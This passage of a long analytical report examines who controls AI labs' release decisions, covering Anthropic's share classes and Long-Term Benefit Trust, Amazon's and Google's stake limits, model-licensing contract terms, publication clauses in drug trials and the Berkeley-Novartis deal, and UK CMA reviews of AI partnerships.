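| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | No |
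| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Confusingly, Class N means opposite things at the two labs. OpenAI's Class N shares choose the whole board, whereas Anthropic's choose nobody.

Microsoft bought non-voting shares in Apple in 1997, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such shares let a company take money from a competitor without giving it a vote in shareholder elections.

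The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote no matter how many other shares exist. In November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic sold another billion shares, the new buyers would share the same 49.9% of the vote with the existing holders.

The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, their share of the vote follows the votes of the Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a shareholder proposal that 60% of the Class A votes support, their share also splits 60–40 and the proposal passes. The founders lose their share once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

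The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has five seats for trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and four of the seats were filled in late October 2026. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that this looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees would have to rely on other people to tell them how dangerous a model was. This is less of a problem when the task is resisting Amazon, because that mainly takes independence.

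In most cases, Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions only indirectly. Its trustees can advise the company and choose directors who will oppose a decision, but the IPO filing denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), published a few days before the filing, stated more broadly that the trust could stop company decisions.

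### Limits on Amazon's and Google's stakes

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to the final prospectus. Amazon also holds notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares, but only while its stake is at or below 12%. If it exchanged them all, it would own 23.6%.

The 12% limit is puzzling, since Amazon is already above it. Perhaps the contract counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. At $83 a share, the $1.5 trillion valuation that Lichtenberg cites implies about 18 billion shares, and Amazon's 1.94 billion would be less than 11% of them.

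The limit on Amazon's stake does little to protect Anthropic, because Amazon can waive it. Amazon chose not to waive it when Anthropic went public. A limit that the investor can waive is more likely to be for the investor's benefit, perhaps because a larger stake would bring extra accounting or legal duties.

Google's limit seems to bind it more firmly. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Google's contract capped its stake, which was then about 14%. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of new Class N shares in November, but the agreement allowed for a smaller purchase if the full one would take Google past an ownership threshold. The rest of the money would then become a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The threshold therefore limits Google's stake in Anthropic but not how much Google can lend the company.

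Caps on non-voting shares have a modest effect on control. An investor with no votes can't elect directors, whether it owns 14.6% or 23.6% of the company. But a larger stake gives the investor more reason to care about each release and Anthropic more reason to keep the investor happy.

Loans and staged payments can also push a lab towards releasing models. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public copies. A lab close to such a target has a reason not to delay a popular model, even if Google never mentions the subject.

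### If Amazon objected to a release

Suppose Anthropic decides to publish the weights of an older Claude model. Amazon objects because it earns fees from selling Claude through its cloud, and customers could now run the old model without paying those fees.

Amazon can't vote against the release or against the directors who approved it. Delaware law lets holders of non-voting shares vote on some changes to a company's charter that would harm them, but publishing a model doesn't change the charter.

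Amazon would also have trouble finding allies on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) listed the directors in early October: Dario and Daniela Amodei, both founders; Yasmin Razavi, elected by holders of voting preferred shares; and three people chosen by the trust. Amazon had not chosen any of them. To block the release at board level, it would have to persuade a majority that its objection was right or that losing its goodwill would be too damaging.

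Selling its shares would not give Amazon much influence either. Class N shares become voting Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so a hostile fund could buy Amazon's stake and vote. The founders would still outvote the fund unless they were deadlocked. Even then, the fund could vote only on shareholder proposals and on the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

Amazon might sue, claiming that the trustees had failed in their duties. But an outside investor may enforce the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). Amazon's shares carry no votes, so they presumably don't count toward that 10%.

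The people who could block the release all work for Anthropic or oversee it. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. The board, as is generally the case, can overrule the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who runs an AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to leave such decisions to the board.

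The trust could also object to a release, but it would usually have to act through the directors it had chosen, and replacing them could take longer than the release itself. The exception is a launch that Anthropic justifies largely by arguing that its model adds little to the risks other companies' models already pose. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report for such a launch, which gives the trustees something close to a veto over it.

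The trust's majority on the board also depends on filling its seats. In early October one of its four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. If the three trust directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, he could have decided the matter. This would have helped Amazon only if it had persuaded him, but the tie-break is an odd weakness in a structure meant to hold the chief executive to account.

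So Amazon could argue its case to Anthropic, and it could use its position as a supplier and seller to press for what it wants. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, and Lichtenberg puts those sales at about 44% of Anthropic's revenue for January to September 2026. In 2023 the share was 11%. A shareholder vote can't end Anthropic's dependence on these sales.

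### Who can overrule the trust?

Critics worried from the beginning that the trust was weaker than it looked. The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June 2026, Fortune described an academic paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

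The override would have been a serious weakness if large investors could have used it against a decision they opposed. loops did not find it in the charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic then published the agreement with its October filing.

After reading the filing, Mowshowitz made a different criticism, that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their Class F share lasts and can overrule the trust together with the employees. According to Popular AI, the employees' Class E shares exist for votes on specified protections. If so, the founders and employees would presumably overrule the trust by changing Anthropic's structure rather than by voting on a particular release.

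Whether this is a flaw depends on whom the trust is meant to restrain. It is hardly a flaw if the trust is meant to restrain Amazon, which has no part in such a vote. Founders and employees might also need a way to remove a trust that no longer served its purpose, especially since the trustees choose their own successors.

If the trust is supposed to stop the company's own leaders, it is a serious flaw that the founders and most employees could take away its power. Suppose the trust's four directors want to hold back a dangerous model that the founders and most employees want to sell. The founders and employees could threaten to do that, and the directors would have to consider the threat before they voted. OpenAI's directors faced a similar problem in November 2023, when most of the staff sided with Altman.

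The founders and employees also have a lot of money at stake. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the price investors paid in November. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but each founder's remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion. A delay that lowered the share price would cost the founders a great deal, and would cost many employees more than they could easily afford.

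Rijo reports that Anthropic employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, and with it their vote. Google would therefore not gain their influence over the trust by hiring a few hundred of them.

Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The same could be said of the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' special share is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up at a time. The trust would still choose the majority of directors, and the staggered terms would slow down an investor who had bought enough Class A shares to win the other seats.

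### An independent board can still be bound

These structures give the two labs good protection against a takeover or a shareholder revolt. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong owner, he offered so much money that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh its public purpose when they receive such an offer. At Anthropic, a bidder would also have to win over the founders, and at OpenAI the Foundation would have to approve the sale.

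The same structures can protect a board that delays a release against investors' wishes. If Anthropic holds back a model and its shares fall by a fifth, investors cannot replace the board. The directors' legal duties to the public allow them to accept such a loss but leave them wide discretion over whether to do so. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

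These limits on an investor's influence do not release a lab from its contracts. In July 2019, OpenAI had a non-profit board with no Microsoft directors, yet it agreed to give Microsoft an exclusive licence under which one model could not be open source for a year. Publishing that model within the year would have breached the agreement even if every director had voted for it. An independent board can freely decide whether to sign such a contract, but later boards are also bound by it.

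It therefore helps if the people who guard a lab's mission hear about a licence before anyone signs it. According to loops, Anthropic's charter, as it stood before the company went public, required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could not veto the transfer, but it could ask its directors to oppose it. OpenAI's Foundation has stronger powers over the company's structure, but the approvals listed in the California memorandum do not clearly cover a licence.

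OpenAI's safety committee has a similar limit. Its authority covers OpenAI and the affiliates OpenAI controls, which do not include Microsoft. If the committee halted a model, only the licence could oblige Microsoft to stop selling it too.

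## Contract terms that protect the lab's decisions

A licence can require the licensee to stop selling a model that the lab has halted, but only if the lab secures that term before signing. The lab's other release decisions also need contract terms, and a vague term is of little use when the lab has a launch date to meet.

Together, six terms would cover all five decisions. For each term, the companies have to agree who decides, how long that party has, what happens if the licensee doesn't reply, and what happens after a breach. The table gives one possible set of answers. Its time periods are illustrative, and a licensee paying billions of dollars would bargain over all of them.

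| Term | Who decides | Deadline | If the licensee doesn't reply | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to publish research | The lab, after reading the licensee's comments | 30 days, or 90 if the licensee is filing a patent | The lab may publish | Damages if the lab publishes early, but no order against publication after the deadline |
| Permission to release weights | An outside tester, using an agreed test | 30 days from the lab's request | The lab may release the model if it passes | An agreed payment if the lab releases a model that fails |
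| API on any host | The lab | None, because the lab needs no approval | The lab goes ahead | A court order against interference |
| Power to suspend the licensee's use of a model | The lab's safety committee | The licensee stops within 24 hours and may appeal afterwards | It must still stop | A court order, and the lab may withhold new models |
| Fixed end date | Nobody, because the contract names the date | The date itself | The licence ends | A court order to stop using the models and delete the weights |
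| Supply guarantee | An arbitrator, if the companies disagree | Supply continues until the arbitrator rules | Supply continues | An order to restore service, plus damages |

### Drafting the terms

A lab needs an express right to publish because a licence usually contains a confidentiality clause. Without that right, the licensee can argue that a paper on training methods gives away secrets the two companies share.

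The contract could let the lab release any model's weights 18 months after the model first went on sale. This would require no measurement, unlike a rule based on benchmark scores, which go out of date as models improve. However, the licensee would risk the weights being released while the model was still selling well. The rule would protect only the licensee's sales, so the lab would still need its own safety review.

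A lab can promise a supplier a lot of business without making its API exclusive to that supplier. When Anthropic announced a computing deal with Amazon, Andy Jassy described a commitment to run the lab's models on Amazon's Trainium chips for the next decade. Customers could still buy Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Amazon's.

The licensee will probably resist the power to suspend more than any other term, because its customers' software could stop working. It may also fear that the lab will falsely claim a safety problem when the licensee's product is outselling the lab's. The simplest protection is to require the lab to suspend its own sales of the model at the same time, which makes a false claim unlikely because the lab would lose revenue too.

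OpenAI could not enforce the safety board's rules when Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India, so a lab might want a technical lock as well as a contractual promise. For example, the licensee's copy might run only with a digital key that the lab renews every week. Engineers with full access to the weights could probably remove the lock, but they would be very unlikely to do so by accident.

The contract should also require the licensee to stop running the models it already has when the license ends. Microsoft's license, which ends in 2032, may not require this. A wind-down period of about six months would give the licensee's customers time to switch.

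A long supply contract doesn't guarantee supply if the supplier can cancel early. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX gave notice on 1 January 2027, Anthropic could lose the capacity on 1 April, more than two years early. The right to cancel also helps Anthropic if its sales disappoint. But a lab that wants protection in a dispute needs a longer notice period and a promise that the supplier will keep the servers on while an arbitrator hears the case, as long as the lab keeps paying.

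### Review and consent

Suppose a lab wants to publish a paper on a cheaper way to train models. Its contract gives the licensee 30 days to comment, which the licensee can extend once by 60 days to apply for a patent. The extension is sensible because in Europe a company generally cannot patent an invention after someone has published it.

The lab sends the licensee its draft on 1 March. If the licensee says nothing, or just dislikes the paper, the lab may publish on 31 March (day 30). If the licensee asks for the 60-day extension, the lab may publish on 30 May (day 90). The licensee can't delay publication any further.

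Under a consent clause, the lab may publish only if the licensee agrees, so the licensee can delay publication indefinitely. Companies often soften such clauses, but this helps the lab less than it might seem.

| Clause | If the licensee says nothing | If the licensee objects | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, with one patent extension | Publish on day 30 | Publish on day 30, or day 90 with the extension | Day 90 |
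| Consent, where silence for 30 days counts as approval | Publish on day 30 | Wait | None |
| Consent, which the licensee may not unreasonably withhold | Wait, or go to court | Wait, or go to court | None |
| Consent, with no conditions | Wait | Wait | None |

Careless contract wording can easily undo the 90-day limit. If each corrected draft starts another 30 days, the licensee can delay the paper indefinitely by asking for a small correction on day 29 of each period. The contract should therefore count the days from the first complete draft, even if the lab later revises it.

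These periods are close to what universities accept. According to UC Davis' *Do Funding Sources Shape Research, Stifle Communication?*, the University of California lets sponsors delay publication only to check for proprietary information or decide whether to file a patent, and for no more than 60 to 90 days.

A delay that is tolerable for a paper may be far too long for a product. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If a licensee could have reviewed the earlier model for 90 days, the next one would have been ready before the review ended. A lab should therefore keep API launches out of the review process.

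### Injunctions and damages

When a company breaks a contract, a court can award damages or grant an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. English and American courts normally award damages and grant an injunction only if money would be inadequate.

Damages usually can't make up for a missed release date. Suppose a lab plans to launch a model on 1 June on servers that its licensee has promised to supply, but the licensee withdraws them on 30 May so that it can launch its own product first. A court might award the lab damages two years later, but that wouldn't restore the June launch. An injunction in the first week of June could still let the lab launch that month.

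The lab would also struggle to prove what it had lost, because a new model has no sales record. If the lab had planned to give the model away, it might have lost no income, and its damages could be close to zero. The universities that wanted the model would have lost something, but they are not parties to the contract.

A licensee may also decide that breaking the contract is worth the damages. If a two-month head start is worth $300 million to it and it expects to pay $100 million in damages, it gains $200 million by breaking its promise. An injunction takes away that choice, since a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court.

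A court that grants an injunction before trial will usually want the lab to cover the licensee's losses if the lab later loses the case. Judges are also reluctant to order one company to run a complicated service for another, because they may have to supervise the work. An order to leave existing servers running at the existing price is easier to enforce than an order to "cooperate". The companies can agree in the contract that damages would be inadequate. A judge doesn't have to accept that clause but may be persuaded by it.

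The licensee can also ask for an injunction. If a lab is about to publish weights, the licensee has a strong argument for stopping it at once, because nobody can undo the release after a trial. This makes the difference between review and consent more important. A lab that publishes without a required consent is breaking its contract, and a judge may well stop it, but under a review clause the licensee has no right left to enforce after day 90.

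### Publication rights in drug trials

Drug companies and medical researchers have agreed to terms like these for decades. Outsiders have been able to study some of these terms because ethics committees keep the protocol, or detailed plan, for each trial.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials in Denmark from 1994–95. In 22 of them, the company owned the data or the manuscript needed its approval. Another 18 had other constraints, such as a right to review the manuscript, and only four had none.

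They found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004. The share in which the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript had risen from half to 61%, according to the blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). That is a difference of only five trials, which could easily be chance. The older sample, unlike the newer one, included only trials that had led to a publication, so it would have missed any trials from 1994–95 that companies had suppressed completely.

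*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) covers a much larger sample of 647 trials with industry involvement from Switzerland, Germany and Canada, which ethics committees approved between 2000 and 2003. The protocols of 456 trials mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 of these (86%) the company could disapprove a manuscript or at least review it.

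Kasenda and colleagues first classified vetoes and rights of review separately, then merged them because the protocols were too ambiguous to distinguish the two reliably. A later study of 42 Danish trials, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021), found that the company could review publications in 30 trials and delay them in 21. In 13 trials the researchers had to comply with the company's comments, which comes close to a consent clause.

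It is harder to tell whether these clauses kept results from the public. In a rough comparison based on figures from Kasenda and colleagues, researchers published 240 of the 393 trials in which the company had a right of review or disapproval (61%), and 28 of the 39 without constraints (72%). One would expect a gap in this direction, but 39 trials are too few to rule out chance. Researchers also sponsored most of the unconstrained trials themselves, so those trials may have differed in other ways. And a company that can demand changes may alter an article without stopping its publication.

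Researchers were much more likely to be free to publish when they had some money of their own or from a public funder. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found restrictions on publication in 29 of the 32 trials that industry fully sponsored, but in only one of the ten that it partly sponsored.

A lab with the right to publish may still choose not to, and OpenAI had its own reasons for secrecy. UC Davis cites a 1997 finding that about one in five life scientists with industry support had delayed results by more than six months, some to protect a funder's interests and others to protect their own scientific lead.

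Drug trials are only partly comparable to AI licensing. In a drug trial, the researchers test the company's product and may find that it doesn't work. An AI lab makes the product, and its licensee mostly wants to keep the lab's methods from competitors. The comparison fits better when the lab does safety research on a model the licensee is already selling, since the licensee could lose customers over a bad result. A leading lab also has more bargaining power than most hospitals that take part in trials. But the studies show that publication limits are common when a company pays for research, and a lab should expect its licensee to ask for one.

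### Berkeley and Novartis

The November 1998 agreement between the University of California, Berkeley, and the Swiss company Novartis is a closer parallel, because a single company supported almost an entire department. Novartis promised the department of plant and microbial biology $25 million over five years. It also gave researchers access to its private database of plant genes, which they could not have built themselves, just as OpenAI could not have built Azure. In return, Novartis got the first right to negotiate licences for about 30% of the department's discoveries.

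According to La Porte (1999), in *Diluting Public Patrimony or Inventive Response to Increasing Knowledge Asymmetries*, Gordon Rausser, a dean at Berkeley, set out conditions and invited five companies to bid. His college rejected the four American bids because it thought they were predatory. A lab that can still choose between several investors could also make them compete on its own terms.

Under the contract, researchers had to wait 90 days before publishing a discovery if Novartis wanted to negotiate a licence for it (Coale, 2000, *$25 million way to go*). La Porte mentions a delay of up to 120 days, which may include a 30-day review before the 90-day wait. Until five years after the agreement ended, researchers also needed Novartis's permission to publish a gene sequence from the company's database, but Novartis had promised not to withhold permission unreasonably.

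An AI contract could make the same distinction. The lab could publish its own training methods after a short review, but it would need the licensee's consent to reveal how the licensee designs its data centres. That seems fair, as long as the licensee can't claim a method as its own just because the lab developed it on the licensee's computers.

The Berkeley terms seem to have caused few problems in practice. Novartis's farm business became part of a new company, Syngenta, in 2000. Dalton (2003), in *Syngenta ends plant-research deal with Berkeley*, reported that the company had reviewed about 375 research abstracts. Kreeger, in *University Bargains with Students' Rights*, reported that many students said the company had not interfered with publication or slowed their work, although the university had angered students by agreeing to the reviews without consulting them.

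Berkeley's faculty senate asked for an outside evaluation of the Novartis agreement, and ten researchers from Michigan State University spent more than two years on it. Blumenstyk (2004) reported in *Peer Reviewers Give Thumbs Down to Berkeley-Novartis Deal* that the sociologist Lawrence Busch, who led the team, said "none of the worst fears came to pass" and none of the greatest hopes did either. Berkeley sought patents on 20 inventions during the agreement. Novartis expressed interest in six and licensed none. The reviewers saw little reason to repeat the agreement.

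This is good evidence that a fixed delay can work, but the test was easy. Novartis licensed nothing, so it had little reason to fight over a paper. Its money also made up only 27% of the department's sponsored-research budget, whereas OpenAI relied on Microsoft for nearly everything in early 2021. In AANS Neurosurgeon's *Information Influence Innovation*, Busch says that a company wanting work closer to product development might have put much more pressure on researchers. Microsoft sells OpenAI's new models the day they are released, so it is much more like that company than like Novartis.

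The reviewers did find harm in a tenure decision, which the publication terms didn't cover. In 2003 Berkeley denied tenure to Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist who had criticised the agreement. The reviewers had "little doubt" that the relationship with Novartis played a part, though they gave no opinion on whether Chapela deserved tenure. A lab that kept every right to publish could have the same problem if its managers stopped promoting people who annoyed the licensee.

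### Products that nobody foresaw

Even a careful contract can leave questions open. OpenAI and Microsoft were arguing about agents within months of agreeing which products had to run on Azure. Coale found that Berkeley's nearly 60-page contract with Novartis didn't settle who owned the information researchers added to Novartis's databases, even though Novartis wanted their work to improve them.

A default rule can cover many of these gaps. If the contract lists the licensee's rights and leaves everything else to the lab, the lab controls any new kind of product until it agrees otherwise. The licensee will want the opposite rule, and a lab that is short of money may have to accept it.

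The companies can also appoint an independent arbiter to classify new products within perhaps 14 days. Each company would propose a classification and the arbiter would have to choose one of the two, which gives both companies a reason to propose something sensible. The arbiter will sometimes be wrong, but a quick decision against the lab may harm it less than a two-year lawsuit that frightens away its customers.

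The arbiter must be able to reach a decision, and a committee with equal numbers from each company may deadlock. A committee with three voting members from each side oversaw Berkeley's relationship with Novartis. If such a committee split evenly over a new product, the result would depend on the default rule for what the lab may do in the meantime.

### Renegotiation under pressure

A lab may also sign a good contract and later concede its best terms to a licensee it depends on, which is the hold-up problem again. A right to leave the contract is a weak defence. Either side could end the Berkeley agreement with a year's notice, but La Porte thought it naive to see this as strong protection, because a department can't easily give up such a large partner.

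Coale suggests staggered end dates as a better defence. A university whose many small grants end at different times loses little if it offends one funder, but all of Berkeley's money from Novartis ended on one date. A lab can likewise have its supply contracts and licences expire in different years, so that it never has to renegotiate everything at once with the same company.

The lab can also make its protective clauses harder to change than the rest of the contract. For example, the contract could require the lab to get consent from its non-profit or trust, and to give 60 days' public notice, before giving up its power to suspend a model. Staff and regulators would then have time to object. This would not help if the lab were about to run out of money and everyone agreed it had to give way, but it would make it much harder for the lab to concede quietly.

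Renegotiation can also help a lab, as it did when OpenAI persuaded Microsoft to give up exclusivity in April 2026. The extra consent should therefore apply only to changes that reduce the lab's control over its releases, so the companies could still agree to increase that control without it.

### Terms that outsiders can't check

These terms are less useful to the public when the contract is secret. A lab can announce that it is free to publish while its contract gives the licensee a veto, and readers cannot check.

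In medicine, Kasenda and colleagues compared 268 published trials with their protocols and found that 197 of the articles (74%) did not mention the trial's publication agreement. In another 25 articles, the authors' statements suggested that they had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials restricted publication. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents they studied, so they could not share their detailed data.

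Medical journals can refuse an article if a sponsor controlled the authors' right to publish. But AI labs can publish papers and models on their own websites, so no editor can ask them about their contracts.

Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose some information. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, including financing agreements with Amazon and Google, but it blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts. Rijo explains that American rules let a company leave out information that it treats as private or confidential if the information is also not material, meaning not important to investors. The details Anthropic withheld included chip prices and units of computing capacity. A company would find it much harder to argue that a licensee's veto over new models was not material. But the company makes that judgement first, and the rules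 don't apply to a lab that stays private.

Labs and licensees could voluntarily publish the key clauses. They have good reasons to keep prices and technical plans secret, but they could redact those and still disclose who decides on a release, the deadline for deciding, whether silence counts as approval, and what the remedy is. If OpenAI and Microsoft published the capability criteria for open-weight models, for instance, outsiders could check whether a particular model met them.

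A published clause would be misleading if a private side letter overrode it. The companies should therefore state that no other agreement changes the published terms, and let an independent lawyer read the full contracts to confirm this.

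## How courts and competition authorities have judged control

Outsiders can't check a secret contract between a lab and its licensee, but competition authorities and courts can order the companies to produce it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined four AI partnerships, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three, and a federal court in California heard three weeks of testimony in Musk's lawsuit. They considered legal questions about mergers, competition and charitable promises. None of them had to decide whether a lab controls its own releases, so their answers bear on release decisions only indirectly.

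### Influence and control in British merger law

British merger rules apply to more than takeovers. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes three levels of control, and an investor can have the lowest level without owning any voting shares.

| Level | What the investor can do | Possible example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals | The lab drops a partnership because its investor objects |
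| De facto control | Determine the policy without majority ownership | The lab launches what the investor wants, when the investor wants it |
| Controlling interest | Determine the policy through ownership | The investor has most of the votes and replaces directors who disagree |

A company's policy means its behaviour in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. A lab's choice of which models to sell, and through which cloud platforms, would clearly count as policy. An investor that moves to a higher level of control can trigger a new review.

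No sharp line separates influence from control, and the CMA looks at commercial reality as well as the contract. Besides votes and board seats, it considers supply contracts, loans and the investor's expertise. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the authority may also consider whether a company is less willing to pursue a strategy that would probably cause conflict with the investor. If a lab decided not to publish a model's weights to avoid annoying its only supplier, that could be evidence of influence even if the supplier never threatened it.

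In 2024 the CMA could review a deal only if the investor had influence over the company receiving the investment and either that company's UK turnover was above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in Britain. The CMA had four months to act after a deal was completed, or after it learned the important facts if that came later.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

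The CMA began looking at whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. It believed Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019, but the deadline for reviewing that had long passed. The CMA's staff had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain.

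Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 but denied controlling it. OpenAI at first said that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. In September 2024 it wrote to the CMA again, this time about Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs", and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The CMA removed the details from the public version. OpenAI was then considering a restructuring, so it had a reason to complain about Microsoft's power. In 2023, when an investigation threatened both companies, it probably had a reason to play that power down.

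Internal documents are better evidence because the companies did not write them for a regulator. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest investor to exert "considerable influence" over the company's commercial policy, although Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's management.

Microsoft could have had more formal power over OpenAI in the early years. The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director of OpenAI's non-profit, but it never used that right. The 2023 agreements did not include it.

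Microsoft could also put pressure on OpenAI through computing power. The CMA found that this had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. But in January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new computing capacity, except for the API. The CMA gave this change particular weight because it made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft.

The CMA also described the licence more precisely than the companies' announcements had. Under the 2019 agreements, Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership. If that covered GPT-3, Microsoft had presumably accepted OpenAI's own API in 2020 as an exception. By 2023 Microsoft's licence was exclusive except for "identical rights retained by OpenAI" and certain technology, including AGI. In English legal terms, that is closer to a sole licence than to a fully exclusive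 one.

OpenAI's right to commercialise its technology still came with restrictions. The CMA redacted part of a sentence about them, which begins "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models". The missing words could be "open source", which would help explain why OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was "now able" to publish some weights, but other words would fit too. Even if that guess is right, a ban on both companies differs from a Microsoft veto, because OpenAI could also have enforced it against Microsoft.

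Two episodes from the first half of 2023 concern OpenAI's freedom to choose its partners. OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the software company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's API instead. Separately, Apple proposed putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal.

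The public version of the decision does not explain why the first collaboration failed, so it is unclear whether Microsoft blocked it. But the outcome resembles the later dispute over Amazon. A competitor of Microsoft could buy access to OpenAI's models like any other customer, but a closer partnership with OpenAI was harder to arrange.

OpenAI sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests. Microsoft pointed out that ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI announced in August 2023, directly targeted Microsoft's existing business customers. OpenAI also became less dependent on Microsoft's money by raising $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors that included Microsoft, and by arranging a $4.4 billion credit facility with banks.

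The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced Altman's return but had not driven it. The board might not have reinstated him without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the directors. The CMA judged that Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was "not decisive". It decided this more than a year before the Musk trial made public the messages in which Nadella and Scott objected to candidates, though it may have seen the messages among Microsoft's documents.

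On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but that it could not set OpenAI's commercial policy. Since Microsoft had not moved to a higher level of control, the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

Some critics suspected that the government had pressed the CMA to put economic growth first, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. They noted that the decision came a day after the inquiry formally opened, as the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* confirms. This is weak evidence of haste, because the CMA had been gathering information for almost fifteen months. However, Microsoft had announced the new computing terms only six weeks before the decision, and the CMA might have reached a different conclusion while Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive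 supplier.

### Mistral and Anthropic

Mistral, a French lab, was a much easier case. Microsoft had invested €15 million in bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, and it had no board seat or special veto. Mistral had agreed to buy computing from Azure and to offer its main commercial models there.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) found that these commitments did not make Mistral so dependent that Microsoft could materially influence its policy. Azure would supply a fairly small part of Mistral's computing, and Mistral already offered models through Amazon and other companies. Mistral also did not need Microsoft's consent for its commercial decisions.

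MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* objected that this dependency test was vague enough to cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. The objection is reasonable for an investor who wants to know in advance whether a deal is safe. But the CMA did name two warning signs, both of which OpenAI had accepted from Microsoft: exclusivity that locks a lab in to one supplier, and terms that restrict how the lab commercialises its technology.

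Amazon stood to gain far more influence over Anthropic than Microsoft did over Mistral. By March 2024 it had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and become its primary cloud provider. It could also consult and advise the company's managers on significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Amazon had the right to hear first of any potential change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer.

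In September 2024 the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) left open whether the partnership gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25%. The CMA therefore could not have reviewed the partnership even if Amazon had material influence.

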